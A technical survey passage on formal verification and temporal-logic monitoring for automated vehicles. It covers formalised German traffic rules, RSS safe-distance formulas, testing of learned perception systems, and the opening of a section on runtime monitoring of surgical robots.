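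Nonlinear systems are harder to verify. Besset, Tillet and Alexandre dit Sandretto (2025), in *Uncertainty Removal in Verification of Nonlinear Systems against Signal Temporal Logic*, trace each unknown verdict back through the formula to the sets that caused it, and recompute only those sets in smaller steps. In a test on an oscillator with two variables, this refinement reduced the time for which the verdict was unknown from 4.5 of the 7 seconds examined to half a second. One check took 0.76 seconds, compared with 16.1 for Lercher and Althoff's method. Much of that difference comes from the underlying software. A similar method took 4.15 seconds in Besset and colleagues' own software, so the targeted refinement itself made the check about five times faster.

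Reachable sets can also help a car plan its path. Kochdumper and Bak predict where another car could be during the next second if it travels at about 30 m/s, can accelerate at up to 9 m/s² in each direction, and obeys a no-overtaking sign. From the predicted set, they remove the forbidden area and every position from which the other car could no longer avoid it. The smaller set leaves the planner more room, but the planned path is safe only if the other driver obeys the sign.

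### Proofs with symbols instead of numbers

Reachability tools of this kind need a number or a range for every parameter, and a time limit. Theorem proving can do without either. In differential dynamic logic, a formula [α] φ means that φ is true at the end of every run of the program α, which may contain differential equations. For a car that brakes at a constant rate b > 0 at a distance d from an obstacle, with speed v ≥ 0, one can prove

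v² ≤ 2bd → [d′ = −v, v′ = −b & v ≥ 0] d ≥ 0

The condition after the & ends the run when the car stops. Since a run may also end at any earlier moment, the formula covers the whole manoeuvre.

The proof uses the quantity 2bd − v². Its rate of change is 2b(−v) − 2v(−b), which is zero, so the quantity stays constant. If it is not negative at the start, 2bd is always at least v², and d can't become negative. This one proof covers every speed, distance and braking rate. With b = 8, it justifies the term v²/16 in the switching rule for the fallback controller.

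Once somebody has proposed 2bd − v², a computer can easily check the rest. Finding such a quantity is usually the hard part, and for a controller that repeatedly chooses between accelerating and braking, it has to remain valid through every cycle. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe the verification of systems that mix software and continuous motion as time-consuming work that requires expertise. (Proofs about needle punctures and laser incisions follow in the section on surgical robots.)

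Differential dynamic logic has no time windows. Ahmad and Jeannin (2021), in *A Program Logic to Verify Signal Temporal Logic Specifications of Hybrid Systems*, add them, using part of STL. Their example is a simplified traction control program that reacts to a skid. The wheels' rotation must fall below a threshold c at some point between 1 and 5 seconds later. While the program brakes, the rotation changes at the rate −k − 10j, where k and j are positive constants of the car. From a starting value r, the car therefore meets the requirement exactly when

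r − 5(k + 10j) < c

The designers learn from this which values of k and j are acceptable, whereas a test with fixed numbers shows only whether one car complies.

The extended logic does not allow one time window directly inside another, so it cannot express the settling pattern F_[0,8] G_[0,5]. It also ignores runs that are too short for the window. If the traction program always stopped after four seconds, the five-second requirement would be provable whatever the wheels did.

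## Writing traffic rules and safe distances as formulas

Traffic law leaves much to the judgement of drivers and courts, but monitoring or proving compliance requires precise, complete formulas. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) gives such formulas in MTL for German motorways, based on the German road traffic regulations, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and advice from lawyers.

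### From a paragraph of law to MTL

Section 4(1) of the German regulations requires drivers, as a rule, to stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop even if it brakes suddenly. The team collected the relevant legal passages, restated them precisely in ordinary language so that lawyers could check the result, defined the predicates and then wrote the formula.

The restated rule requires a car to keep a safe distance from every vehicle ahead of it in its lane, with one exception. If another vehicle cuts in and makes the gap too short, the car has a fixed time to restore the distance, counted from the start of the cut-in. The team set this time to three seconds. In the notation used here, the formula is

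G ((same lane ∧ ahead ∧ ¬O_[0,3] ↑cutting in) → safe distance)

The monitor evaluates the rule separately for each vehicle within sensor range. The "once" operator checks whether that vehicle began to cut in during the past three seconds. If it did, the rule does not apply for now.

The formula is more lenient than the wording because it permits anything for three seconds, even accelerating towards the other vehicle. But it is strict about when the three seconds start, which is when the other vehicle first enters the lane. If that vehicle takes two seconds to finish moving into the lane, the car behind has only one second left.

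The safe distance comes from a simple calculation. For a rear car with speed v_r and a front car with speed v_f, it is

d = v_r²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f) + v_r·t

where b_r and b_f are the strongest braking of the rear and front car and t is the rear car's reaction time. The first two terms are the cars' braking distances, and the third is the distance the rear car covers before it reacts. § 4(1) gives no values for b_r, b_f or t. The team chose 10 m/s², 10.5 m/s² and 0.3 seconds. If both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the safe distance is 45 − 42.9 + 9 = 11.1 metres. With a reaction time of one second, which is more realistic for a human driver, it is 32.1 metres.

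*Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) extended the method to intersections. Both papers had to assign numbers to many vague terms.

| Term | What the formulas count as such |
|---|---|
| Abrupt braking without reason | braking at more than 2 m/s², or by that much harder than the car ahead |
| Impeding traffic | driving at least 54 km/h below the highest permitted speed |
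| Only slightly faster than the lane to the left | less than 20 km/h faster |
| Congestion | at least three vehicles ahead in the lane at 10 km/h or less |
| Stopping at a stop sign | standing still for 3 seconds, less than 1 metre from the line |
| Endangering another vehicle at an intersection | making it brake at 1 m/s² or more within 15 metres, or crossing its path less than 1 second before it or 0.5 seconds after it |

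The formula for stop signs requires a car passing the line to have "once" stood still there for three seconds. Because "once" has no time limit, a car that stopped at one sign would satisfy the formula at the next without stopping. The paper avoids this by assuming that each recording contains only one intersection.

The rule for yellow lights has a more serious flaw. The rule is meant to forbid a car from crossing if it could have stopped with moderate braking, at no more than 4 m/s². The formula uses "since" to test whether stopping has been possible at every moment since the light turned yellow, including the present one. A car that had plenty of room but drove on at normal speed can no longer stop when it reaches the line, so the test fails and the violation goes undetected. To catch this car, the formula would have to test only the moment when the light changed.

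More recent projects use formal rules to check software that plans or drives. *SanDRA* (2025) checks manoeuvres proposed by a large language model against rules that include the safe-distance rule, rewritten in LTL for finite traces. Putting the rule in the prompt instead would leave the model to interpret it. *ProbGuard* (2025) handles traffic laws of the form "if A, then B within K seconds", such as a requirement to move off soon after a light turns green. It translates each STL formula into a small state machine with a violation state, so that a probabilistic model can predict whether the car will reach that state. Researchers also continue to translate law into logic. *MakSafe* (2026) is a framework for specifying road safety rules and checking compliance with them, and *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) turns traffic rules into Prolog, a logic programming language.

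### What recorded drivers did

Maierhofer and colleagues applied their motorway rules to more than 2,500 vehicles, mostly from highD, a dataset of drone recordings of German motorways. Each recording lasted several seconds.

| Rule | Vehicles that broke it |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 37.1% |
| Obey speed limits | 22.1% |
| Do not brake abruptly without reason | 5.1% |
| Do not drive faster than traffic to the left | 0.8% |
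| Do not impede traffic | 0.2% |
| Do not stop | 0% |
| Do not reverse or make a U-turn | 0% |
| Leave an emergency lane in congestion | 0% |
| At least one of these rules | 63.4% |

If the violations were independent, about 54% of the vehicles would have broken at least one rule. The actual figure is higher because the drivers who followed too closely and those who drove too fast were mostly different people. A driver close behind another car may have no room to speed.

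Some of these figures depend heavily on the chosen parameters. Hardly anyone impeded traffic, but a car counted only if it was 54 km/h too slow. Every vehicle satisfied the emergency-lane rule because no congestion occurred. The reaction time of 0.3 seconds is short for human drivers, and a longer one would have produced more violations of the distance rule. On the other hand, if a cut-in began just before the recording, the "once" operator does not detect it, and the violation is attributed to the driver behind.

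The printed definition of unnecessary braking uses an implication where it needs an "and", so it also covers every car that is not braking. The team's program must have used a different definition, because otherwise far more than 5.1% of vehicles would have broken the rule.

In inD, a similar dataset, about 90% of vehicles at two intersections complied with the stop-sign rule. Maierhofer and colleagues point out that this is a poor result, because most of the vehicles never passed the stop sign and so complied automatically. More than about a fifth of those that did pass it must have broken the rule. Many rolled through slowly, and some stopped on the line or just after it. Nearly all vehicles gave way correctly.

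*Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) measured how far drivers fell short of a safe distance. It also started from § 4(1), but used the American recommendation to stay three seconds behind the car ahead because its recordings came from the United States. Drivers fell short of this recommendation by about 10% on average. At 30 m/s, three seconds is 90 metres, eight times the distance that Maierhofer and colleagues derived from § 4(1).

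### Responsibility-sensitive safety

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua started from a more general legal principle, the duty of care in tort law. This duty requires people to take reasonable care when they do things that could harm others. The three researchers, who worked at the driver assistance and self-driving technology company Mobileye, called their interpretation of the duty responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS).

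RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes an accident and can compensate for reasonable mistakes by others. It does not guarantee that the car will never be in an accident, because a car with other cars on all sides cannot escape if one of them swerves into it. Only staying off the road would rule this out. RSS formalises five rules: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on the right of way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

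For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum safe distance is

d_min = max(0, v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max))

The values in the table come from Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues (2019), in *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles*.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| v_r, v_f | speeds of the rear and front car | measured |
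| ρ | response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
| a | highest acceleration of the rear car during the response time | 5.5 m/s² |
| b_min | braking that the rear car achieves at least, after the response time | 4 m/s² |
| b_max | hardest braking of the front car | 10 m/s² |

The formula describes a bad case in which the front car brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car accelerates for half a second before it reacts and then brakes only moderately. If both cars start at 30 m/s, the safe distance is 15 + 0.7 + 134.1 − 45 = 104.8 metres.

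Most of the difference from the 11.1 metres above comes from the braking assumptions. If the rear car could rely on 8 m/s² instead of 4, it would need only 37.7 metres. A response time of two seconds would increase the distance to 236.1 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a very high b_max covers almost every real braking manoeuvre but makes a car treat everything ahead as stationary, which would prevent traffic from flowing normally.

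The rules also specify a "proper response" for when the gap becomes too short. For ρ seconds, the rear car may do anything except accelerate at more than a. It must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops before then, it must not move off.

The proof that this prevents rear-end collisions considers each dangerous period in turn. A period begins when the gap has just shrunk to d_min, which leaves the rear car enough room to stop in time. Outside these periods, the gap is larger than d_min, so the cars can't collide. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verified the same-direction rule. The guarantee fails if the front car brakes harder than b_max or reverses.

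A car can work out its proper response to each neighbour separately and obey the strictest limit. This works because the rules never require a car to speed up when another approaches from behind. If they did, a car between two others might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

### Half a second in STL

The distance formula contains no temporal operators, but the proper response changes after ρ seconds, so its formula needs time windows. Hekmatnejad and colleagues use an operator called "release", written R. The formula p R_I q requires q to hold at every moment in the window I, unless p has become true by then. With "safe" for a gap larger than d_min and a_r and a_f for the two cars' accelerations, their STL formula is

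G ((safe ∧ X ¬safe) → X (first ∧ then))

first = safe R_[0,0.5) (a_r ≤ 5.5 ∧ a_f ≥ −10)

then = safe R_[0.5,∞) (a_r ≤ −4 ∧ a_f ≥ −10)

The left side of the arrow is true at the last sample before the gap becomes too short. During the next half second, the rear car may still accelerate, within the limit. After that it must brake at 4 m/s² or more. Both requirements end once the gap is safe again. The formula also limits how hard the front car may brake, so either car can cause a violation. The monitoring tool reports which predicate determined the robustness, and this shows which car broke its limit.

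The team applied this formula, with its counterpart for sideways motion, to 29 recorded motorway scenes from the CommonRoad benchmark collection. They found violations in 5.9% of cases. But these formulas apply only when a safe situation becomes dangerous, so they don't cover two cars that were already too close at the start. Adding a formula for such cars raised the share to 12.3%.

These are percentages of pairs of cars. The scenes contained 48 cars on average, and the monitor compared each with about nine neighbours, which gives roughly 12,250 pairs. One driver can belong to many pairs, so the figures cannot be compared with the 37.1% of vehicles that broke the distance rule on German motorways. Hekmatnejad and colleagues conclude that drivers do not often violate RSS if they react fast.

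For one busy scene, the team also varied the parameters and counted the violations.

| Assumptions | ρ = 0.3 s | ρ = 0.5 s | ρ = 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low accelerations, front car brakes at up to 5 m/s², rear car at 6 or more | 20 | 33 | 435 |
| As in the main study | 90 | 204 | 606 |
| High accelerations, front car brakes at up to 15 m/s², rear car at 2 or more | 261 | 583 | 902 |

The first row should be given little weight because the derivation of d_min assumes that b_min is smaller than b_max, and here it is larger. With ρ = 0.3 seconds and both cars at 30 m/s, the formula gives a safe distance of zero, although the rear car could come three metres closer before it began to fall back. Even without this row, the number of violations for the same traffic ranges from 90 to 902.

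### When two rules conflict

Suppose a car is 50 metres behind another and both are travelling at 30 m/s. With the parameters of Hekmatnejad and colleagues, RSS requires the rear car to brake at 4 m/s² or more. The motorway rules of Maierhofer and colleagues forbid this as unnecessary braking, because 50 metres is well above the safe distance they define and the car ahead isn't braking.

A manufacturer can avoid this conflict by choosing one set of rules, but rules within one set can conflict too. If a pedestrian steps onto the road, a car may have to cross a solid line to keep enough clearance. One solution is to write an exception into the solid-line rule, like the exception for cut-ins, but this approach requires someone to foresee every conflict.

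Another solution is to rank the rules. Maierhofer and colleagues refer to "rulebooks", which order rules by importance for cases in which a car must break one rule to satisfy another. *Formal Methods to Comply with Rules of the Road in Autonomous Driving* (Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that ranks clearance to pedestrians first, then staying in lane, then the speed limit. The table applies this ranking to three manoeuvres with invented numbers.

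| Manoeuvre | Clearance too small by | Over the solid line by | Too fast by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0.5 m | 0 | 0 |
| Swerve | 0 | 0.8 m | 0 |
| Speed up and swerve less | 0 | 0.3 m | 2 m/s |

If "and" joins the three rules into one formula, the robustness of each manoeuvre is its worst margin: −0.5, −0.8 and −2. A planner that maximises robustness would brake in lane and pass too close to the pedestrian, because half a metre is numerically the smallest violation.

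A lexicographic ranking compares manoeuvres on the most important rule first and uses the next rule only to break ties, much as a dictionary orders words letter by letter. Braking in lane is eliminated on the first rule. The other two manoeuvres tie on clearance, and the third ranks first because it crosses the line by less. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) applies such a ranking to rules in STL.

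The result isn't obviously right, because many people would rather see the car cross the line a little further than speed up near a pedestrian. This ranking allows any amount of speeding to avoid crossing the solid line by even one more centimetre. A one-centimetre difference in clearance, which may be only sensor error, also overrides every lower-ranked rule. Treating small differences as ties would help, but then someone has to decide what counts as small. Mehdipour and colleagues reviewed the field and found few studies of competing rules and no consensus on how far autonomous vehicles should follow ranked rules.

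### Can "reasonable care" be a number?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that every driver relies on unstated assumptions about what other road users can reasonably be expected to do, because anyone who prepared for the worst would be unable to drive. RSS states these assumptions explicitly, as numbers. Without a formal model, they say, developers would have to demonstrate safety through miles driven. Showing that a car causes at most one death in a billion hours would take about 30 billion miles, and the count would start again after every change to the planning software.

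Maierhofer and colleagues argue that traffic rules are vague partly because courts have to decide cases with little evidence, whereas an autonomous car records its surroundings and can apply precise rules. They do not expect strict compliance to hold up traffic, because autonomous cars react faster than people.

The main objection is that what counts as careful depends on social norms. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues themselves describe these norms as fluid and note that courts clarify them one accident at a time. Sogokon and colleagues report a criticism of RSS in particular, that it focuses on not causing accidents instead of avoiding them. The fifth rule partly answers this criticism by requiring a car to prevent an accident where it safely can, whoever is at fault. Maierhofer and colleagues also object that RSS has no legal basis because it is not derived from national law.

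Thresholds seem more defensible for following distances than for other duties. Physics determines the general form of the distance formula, and engineers can measure the few remaining values, such as braking strength, and set different ones for wet or icy roads. "Endangering" another driver is harder to define because people can disagree about what to measure. Under the braking test for intersections, a driver who causes someone to brake gently from 14 metres away has endangered them, but a driver who forces someone to brake hard from 16 metres away has not. Engineers can program and test such a definition, but a court may well disagree with the result in both cases.

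Even for distances, someone with authority has to choose the values. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to do it, and Hekmatnejad and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the wide range in their violation counts. In 2022, Maierhofer and colleagues wrote that without formal intersection rules, autonomous vehicles probably cannot be certified to drive among human drivers. These are researchers' proposals and predictions, not regulators' requirements. Formalising a standard can involve a similar choice. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) expresses the dangerous situations in an international standard for automated driving as temporal formulas, with the RSS distance as the measure of danger. The researchers chose that measure themselves, and they note that another, such as the time left before a collision, would also work.

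## Testing driving systems that rely on learned perception

Traffic rules written as formulas assume that the positions and speeds of other road users are known. For example, a program can evaluate the predicate "the pedestrian is more than 2.5 metres away" only if it has the distance to the pedestrian. A simulator can supply that distance because it placed the pedestrian. On the road, a car has only the output of its own perception system, in which neural networks trained on example images detect objects and classify them as, for example, "car" or "pedestrian".

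A stricter threshold can compensate for moderate measurement errors, but not for a failure to detect a pedestrian. A monitor that checks the rule for each detected object will not check it for that pedestrian, so the rule counts as satisfied even while the car drives towards them.

Inconsistent classification can be just as dangerous. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) describes the 2018 accident in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle hit a pedestrian. Different sensors had detected the pedestrian, but the software did not settle on one class and so could not predict the pedestrian's path.

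### Requirements for the sensors and for the whole car

*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019) describes tests of a simulated car together with its perception system. The simulator renders camera images and imitates radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. SqueezeDet, a small neural network, detects cars and pedestrians in the images, and a simple controller brakes when it predicts a collision. Testing the network alone would not show how much its errors matter, because the rest of the car may compensate for them.

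The team wrote five requirements in STL:

- R1: The car does not collide with anything.
- R2: A sensor detects every object visible to it within a time t₁.
- R3: A sensor's error about an object's position does not stay large for longer than t₁.
- R4: No collision follows shortly after a period in which a sensor detected the object poorly or not at all.
- R5: The car does not brake hard for long without need, or brake and release repeatedly.

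R2 to R4 compare what the sensors report with what is really there, so they need the simulator's knowledge. In the notation used here, R2 is

G ((visible ∧ ¬detected) → F_[0,t₁] (detected ∨ ¬visible))

With t₁ = 1 second and 25 images a second, even a camera that detects a pedestrian in only every 25th image satisfies R2, since the next detection is always less than a second away. Replacing the right side of R2 with the settling pattern, F_[0,1] G_[0,2] (detected ∨ ¬visible), would require the detection to last.

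In the main test scenario, a pedestrian steps onto the road in front of a parked car. The tests vary 13 quantities: the speed and lane position of the approaching car, the pedestrian's walking speed, the model of the parked car, and three colour values each for the parked car, the pedestrian's shirt and the pedestrian's trousers. Colours are included because they affect the network in combination. In one set of images, SqueezeDet detected the pedestrian but missed a white car, and with a different model of white car it did the reverse.

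There are too many such combinations to test them all, so Tuncali and colleagues used a covering array, a short list of tests in which every combination of values for any two quantities, or any three, occurs at least once. For example, ten quantities with three possible values each have 59,049 combinations, but fewer than 20 well-chosen tests cover every pair of values. For the pedestrian scenario, the team covered all triples of the four quantities they considered most important and all pairs of the rest, which took 195 tests. Starting from the tests that had passed most narrowly, they then used simulated annealing to run a robustness-guided search of up to 300 more simulations for each requirement.

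| Requirement | Violations in the 195 tests | Further violations found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| R1: no collision | 67 | 5 |
| R2: timely detection by the camera | 65 | 8 |
| R4: no collision after poor detection | 67 | 12 |

Of the 195 tests, 67 violated R1 and 67 violated R4. These must be the same 67 tests, because every violation of R4 includes a collision and so also violates R1. Every collision therefore followed a period of poor detection. At least two of these collisions occurred in tests that satisfied R2, which is possible because R4 also counts large position errors as poor detection.

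Tuncali and colleagues report only a correlation between poor detection and the collisions, which does not show that one caused the other. The scenario is also physically demanding. The car is 1.4 seconds away when the pedestrian is directly in front of it. At 30 m/s, the highest speed tested, that is 42 metres, but the car needs 56 metres to stop when braking at 8 m/s², so it has to react while the pedestrian is still stepping out.

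R4 is more useful when some collisions are entirely the other driver's fault. In a second scenario, the car turns left at a junction while another car runs a red light, sometimes so fast that no reaction could prevent a collision. A search for violations of R1 would mostly return these unavoidable collisions. With R4, the search took 58 simulations to find a collision that followed a perception error. The car had misjudged the other car's position, predicted no collision and started its emergency braking too late. In a third scenario with two cars turning left, the search took 232 simulations to find a violation of R5. The car released its brakes at 5.46, 5.60 and 5.85 seconds, although the two cars were never on course to collide.

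A failure rate of 67 in 195 is weak evidence about cars on the road, because the team deliberately used simplified driving software to evaluate the testing method and chose difficult situations. The approach is also slow, since every candidate needs a complete simulation. Elimelech and colleagues, whose search over surroundings was described earlier, reduce the computation by changing the surroundings a little at a time and simulating only the part of the drive that changes. Their method outperformed the alternatives they tried on an obstacle-avoiding car with a neural-network controller.

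### Scenarios written as programs

*Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) distinguishes four levels of detail for describing test scenarios, a classification that goes back to the German research project PEGASUS. A functional scenario is a description in ordinary language, such as "a pedestrian steps out in front of a parked car". An abstract scenario states the same relations formally, a logical scenario adds ranges for the quantities, and a concrete scenario fixes every value so that a simulator can run it.

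Scenic is a programming language for turning ranges of scenario parameters into concrete values. A Scenic program places cars and pedestrians relative to the road and to each other, describes their behaviour, and leaves some quantities random. In one program, a car follows its lane for a random time and then brakes with random force. The companion toolkit VerifAI uses robustness to guide its search for values of the random quantities that lead to violations of an MTL formula. RoadLogic is similar but starts from OpenSCENARIO DSL, another scenario language, and combines it with logic-based search, motion planning and runtime monitoring.

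In their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Safety assurance of autonomous vehicles using temporal logic in scenario-based simulations*, Edviken and Lundström (2021) applied Scenic and VerifAI to a trajectory planner from the Swedish company Zenseact. The planner decides how strongly a car should accelerate or brake. It received the lanes and the positions and speeds of other cars directly from the driving simulator CARLA, so perception errors could not have caused any of the violations. For the same reason, the tests don't show how the planner performs when its sensors report another car in the wrong place.

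The thesis describes three tests of 50 simulations each, with each simulation covering ten seconds of driving.

| Scenario | MTL requirement | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| The car ahead brakes | always keep a distance proportional to one's own speed | 16 |
| The car ahead brakes | always keep the RSS distance | 16 |
| Another car cuts in | never brake hard unless traffic justifies it | 19 |

VerifAI was searching for violations, so these numbers are not failure rates. The planner broke the two distance rules the same number of times, but in different situations. It broke the simple rule at a wide range of speeds but never broke the RSS rule when its own car was slow. This difference makes sense because the RSS distance takes the speed of the car ahead into account.

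"Unless traffic justifies it" was the hardest phrase to formalise. Edviken and Lundström decided that hard braking is justified if the gap has been too short for the whole of the past half second:

G (hard braking → H_[0,0.5] gap too short)

Under this rule, a car that brakes hard 0.3 seconds after the gap becomes too short is at fault, even though a quick reaction is desirable. If it waits another 0.2 seconds, it complies. The two students fixed the window at half a second because their MTL software did not allow a window that depends on the situation. They did not find the 19 violations very interesting in themselves, since they had partly invented the requirement.

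Testing one component in isolation was also harder than expected. The simulator needs throttle and brake positions, but the planner outputs a desired acceleration, so the students had to write a controller to convert it. The controller may have caused some of the violations. The students suggest stating requirements for the planner's output instead of the resulting motion. They did not reproduce the violations in Zenseact's own test environment.

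### From the simulator to a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) examined whether failures found in simulation also happen to real cars. They used Scenic and VerifAI to select tests for a real car running the open-source driving software Apollo at an industrial test site. In each test, a pedestrian crossed the car's path. The safety rule, written in MTL, required the car always to stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian. After 1,294 simulations, the team chose seven test cases and ran them on the track, for a total of 23 runs.

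| Result in simulation | Test cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 (62.5%) |
| Safe | 5 | 15 | 1 (6.7%) |

Unsafe behaviour was about nine times as frequent in the cases that had failed in simulation. This is good evidence that testers can use the simulator to choose situations worth trying on a track, where every run takes time and equipment.

The 62.5% is much weaker as an estimate of how many simulated failures are real. The eight runs were not independent, because they repeated only two test cases, and even if they had been, the 95% confidence interval would extend from about 24% to 91%. The figure mainly describes how reliably those two failures recurred, and a third might have recurred every time or never.

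The bottom row matters more for a safety argument. One of the 15 runs that the simulation predicted would be safe was not, and with so few runs, the true share of such predictions that are wrong could be as high as 32%. Testers can confirm a simulated failure by reproducing it once on the track, but they would need many more runs than this experiment had to confirm that a simulated success is reliable.

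### Rules for a detector's output

On public roads, no simulator supplies the true positions, but testers can still check whether a perception system contradicts itself from one moment to the next. The usual accuracy scores do not measure this, because they treat each image separately. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of the images from a ten-second drive, at 25 images a second. Its score is the same whether the 25 misses are isolated, with gaps too short to matter, or consecutive, forming a one-second gap in which a car at 15 m/s travels 15 metres. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025), an overview of a widely used family of detectors, notes that most of their benchmarks still consist of single images, and that image-by-image detection can become unstable when something briefly hides or blurs an object.

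STL is awkward for stating rules about detected objects because it needs a fixed list of signals, and the number of objects in view keeps changing. Timed quality temporal logic (TQTL), which Dokhanchi and colleagues introduced in 2018, can refer to "every object in this image" and to an object's class and the detector's confidence in it. It uses the time variables of TPTL to compare different moments. Spatio-temporal perception logic (STPL), by Hekmatnejad and colleagues, also treats the box that a detector draws around an object as a set of points. Formulas can then require that two boxes overlap, or that every three-dimensional box contain at least one lidar point.

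The requirement that a detected object must neither vanish nor change class during the next two images can be written as

G ∀a@x. G (images since x ≤ 2 → ∃b (b = a ∧ class(b) = class(a)))

The prefix ∀a@x picks each object a in the current image and stores the moment as x. Each of the next two images must then contain an object b with the same identity number as a, and b's class in that image, class(b), must match a's class at moment x. The formula combines simplified versions of two requirements from Hekmatnejad and colleagues, who checked theirs on SqueezeDet's output for six consecutive street images from KITTI, a public dataset for driving research. The output violated both requirements. The table shows what SqueezeDet reported in one part of the picture.

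| Time (s) | Detected objects, with the detector's confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | cyclist (0.75), pedestrian (0.63) |
| 0.04 | cyclist (0.57) |
| 0.08 | pedestrian (0.65) |
| 0.12 | cyclist (0.59), pedestrian (0.72) |
| 0.16 | pedestrian (0.80) |
| 0.20 | cyclist (0.62), pedestrian (0.68) |

Whenever both classes appear, the pedestrian's box lies entirely inside the cyclist's, so this is probably one person on a bicycle. A planner that relied on each image's classification alone would have to change its prediction of the person's path several times in a fifth of a second. A less strict rule could allow brief errors, for example by requiring the right class in four images out of five.

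The same recording shows that the formula depends on the identity numbers, which normally come from a tracking program. A pedestrian on the right has number 4 in the first image and number 3 in the second. Under the formula, object 4 counts as having vanished, although the detector still detects the pedestrian. The formula can avoid identity numbers by requiring an object of the same class whose box overlaps the old one. This works only if the camera takes images quickly enough for an object to overlap its previous position.

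Objects can also disappear for legitimate reasons, such as leaving the picture. A more careful STPL formula therefore applies only to objects that the detector was confident about and that were not near the edge. It requires that if such an object disappears, another object must be in front of it. Hekmatnejad and colleagues used this formula to check KITTI's own labels, in particular the label "largely occluded", and found inconsistencies in 17 of the 21 recordings. In one recording of 390 images, the check took less than two seconds and flagged three images. In each, a car's label had changed from "partly occluded" to "largely occluded" since the previous image, which was inconsistent with the other labels.

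This matters beyond KITTI because developers use such labels both to train detectors and to test them. The formula only detects an inconsistency, so a person still has to decide which label is wrong.

Rules that compare several objects take more computation, since a monitor may have to try every combination. A formula with three object variables has 125 combinations per image when five objects are in view, and 8,000 when there are 20. Some rules can still be monitored during a drive. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) presents a monitor for TQTL with added spatial operators and connects it to CARLA and the Robot Operating System. In a 2022 research poster, *Spatio-Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems*, Yang and Deshmukh show a street video in which a detector loses the boxes around several pedestrians over six images. They report that PerceMon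 can recognise such occlusions before they happen.

Consistency rules can sometimes reveal an object that a system missed earlier. One STPL formula requires a car approaching from ahead to have been present in the previous image. In a recording from the nuScenes dataset, a car was visible to the camera but had no lidar points and no label. In the next image it had both, which violated the formula and revealed the omission one image late. A detector that misses a pedestrian in every image violates no consistency rule of this kind, and a detector that reports nothing at all satisfies the formula about vanishing objects. Testers need a second source of information to find such a pedestrian, such as another sensor or a person who labels the images.

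## Surgical robots and closed-loop medical devices

Timed logic is much rarer in surgical robotics than in driving. Hoxha used a needle puncture to illustrate an MTL safety requirement, but no published study seems to have monitored or verified a surgical robot with MTL or STL. The Utrecht project writes its rules in LTL. Other researchers have proved properties of robot controllers using differential dynamic logic or hybrid automata, which combine discrete modes with continuous motion. A group at the University of Virginia trains programs to detect errors in a robot's movements, without using temporal logic. Work with STL is more advanced for insulin delivery devices, where there are fewer signals and danger develops over hours.

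### What surgeons want to be warned about

*Run-time verification of robot-assisted surgery using visual input* (Gogoladze, van Jaarsveld and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 32 surgeons at an international course on stomach and oesophagus surgery. The surgeons could choose any of 11 events that a warning system might report. The table shows six of these events and whether a monitor with only the camera image could detect each one.

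| Event | Surgeons who chose it | Detectable from video? |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive force on tissue | 81% | no |
| Active energy source too near a vital structure | 75% | no |
| Irregular tool movement | 75% | in principle |
| Instrument hits a vital structure | 75% | in principle |
| Camera moves away from active bleeding | 41% | in principle |
| Instrument leaves the camera view | 34% | yes |

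The surgeons rated how much they would benefit from such a system at an average of 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Experienced surgeons were interested too. The seven experts, who had each performed more than 100 robot-assisted removals of the oesophagus, chose 6.4 events on average, and the 25 trainees chose 5.6. But the surgeons had not worked with such a system when they answered, so the survey can't show how many false warnings they would tolerate.

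An outside monitor cannot check the first two rows because Intuitive Surgical, which makes the widely used da Vinci robot, does not give hospitals or researchers access to the interface for its sensors. A formula such as G (force ≤ f_max) is easy to write, but the monitor has no force signal to evaluate it on, and no signal for whether an energy source is on. Gogoladze and colleagues noted in 2024 that the operating surgeon also does not feel resistance when an instrument touches something.

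The research version of the robot lets outsiders read its sensors, but in 2024 the Utrecht team recorded only positions, orientations, speeds and gripper angles from it, not forces. The manufacturer could connect a monitor to its own sensors, so the obstacle is access.

### Fifteen minutes of stomach surgery

For its first trial in an operating theatre, the team chose the easiest event to detect, although only about a third of the surgeons had asked for it. The rule was G (in view), which requires all four kinds of surgical instrument to be visible at all times.

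A laptop-class graphics card received the surgeon's video at 25 frames a second. A neural network marked each instrument's pixels, and an instrument counted as visible if it had more than 50. The monitoring program NuRV then checked the LTL formula. The two steps together took 31 milliseconds per frame on average and 36 at most, just under the 40 milliseconds between frames. NuRV never took more than 6.1 milliseconds, so switching to another logic would hardly affect the speed. The team names RTAMT, the STL library described earlier, as a candidate for later work.

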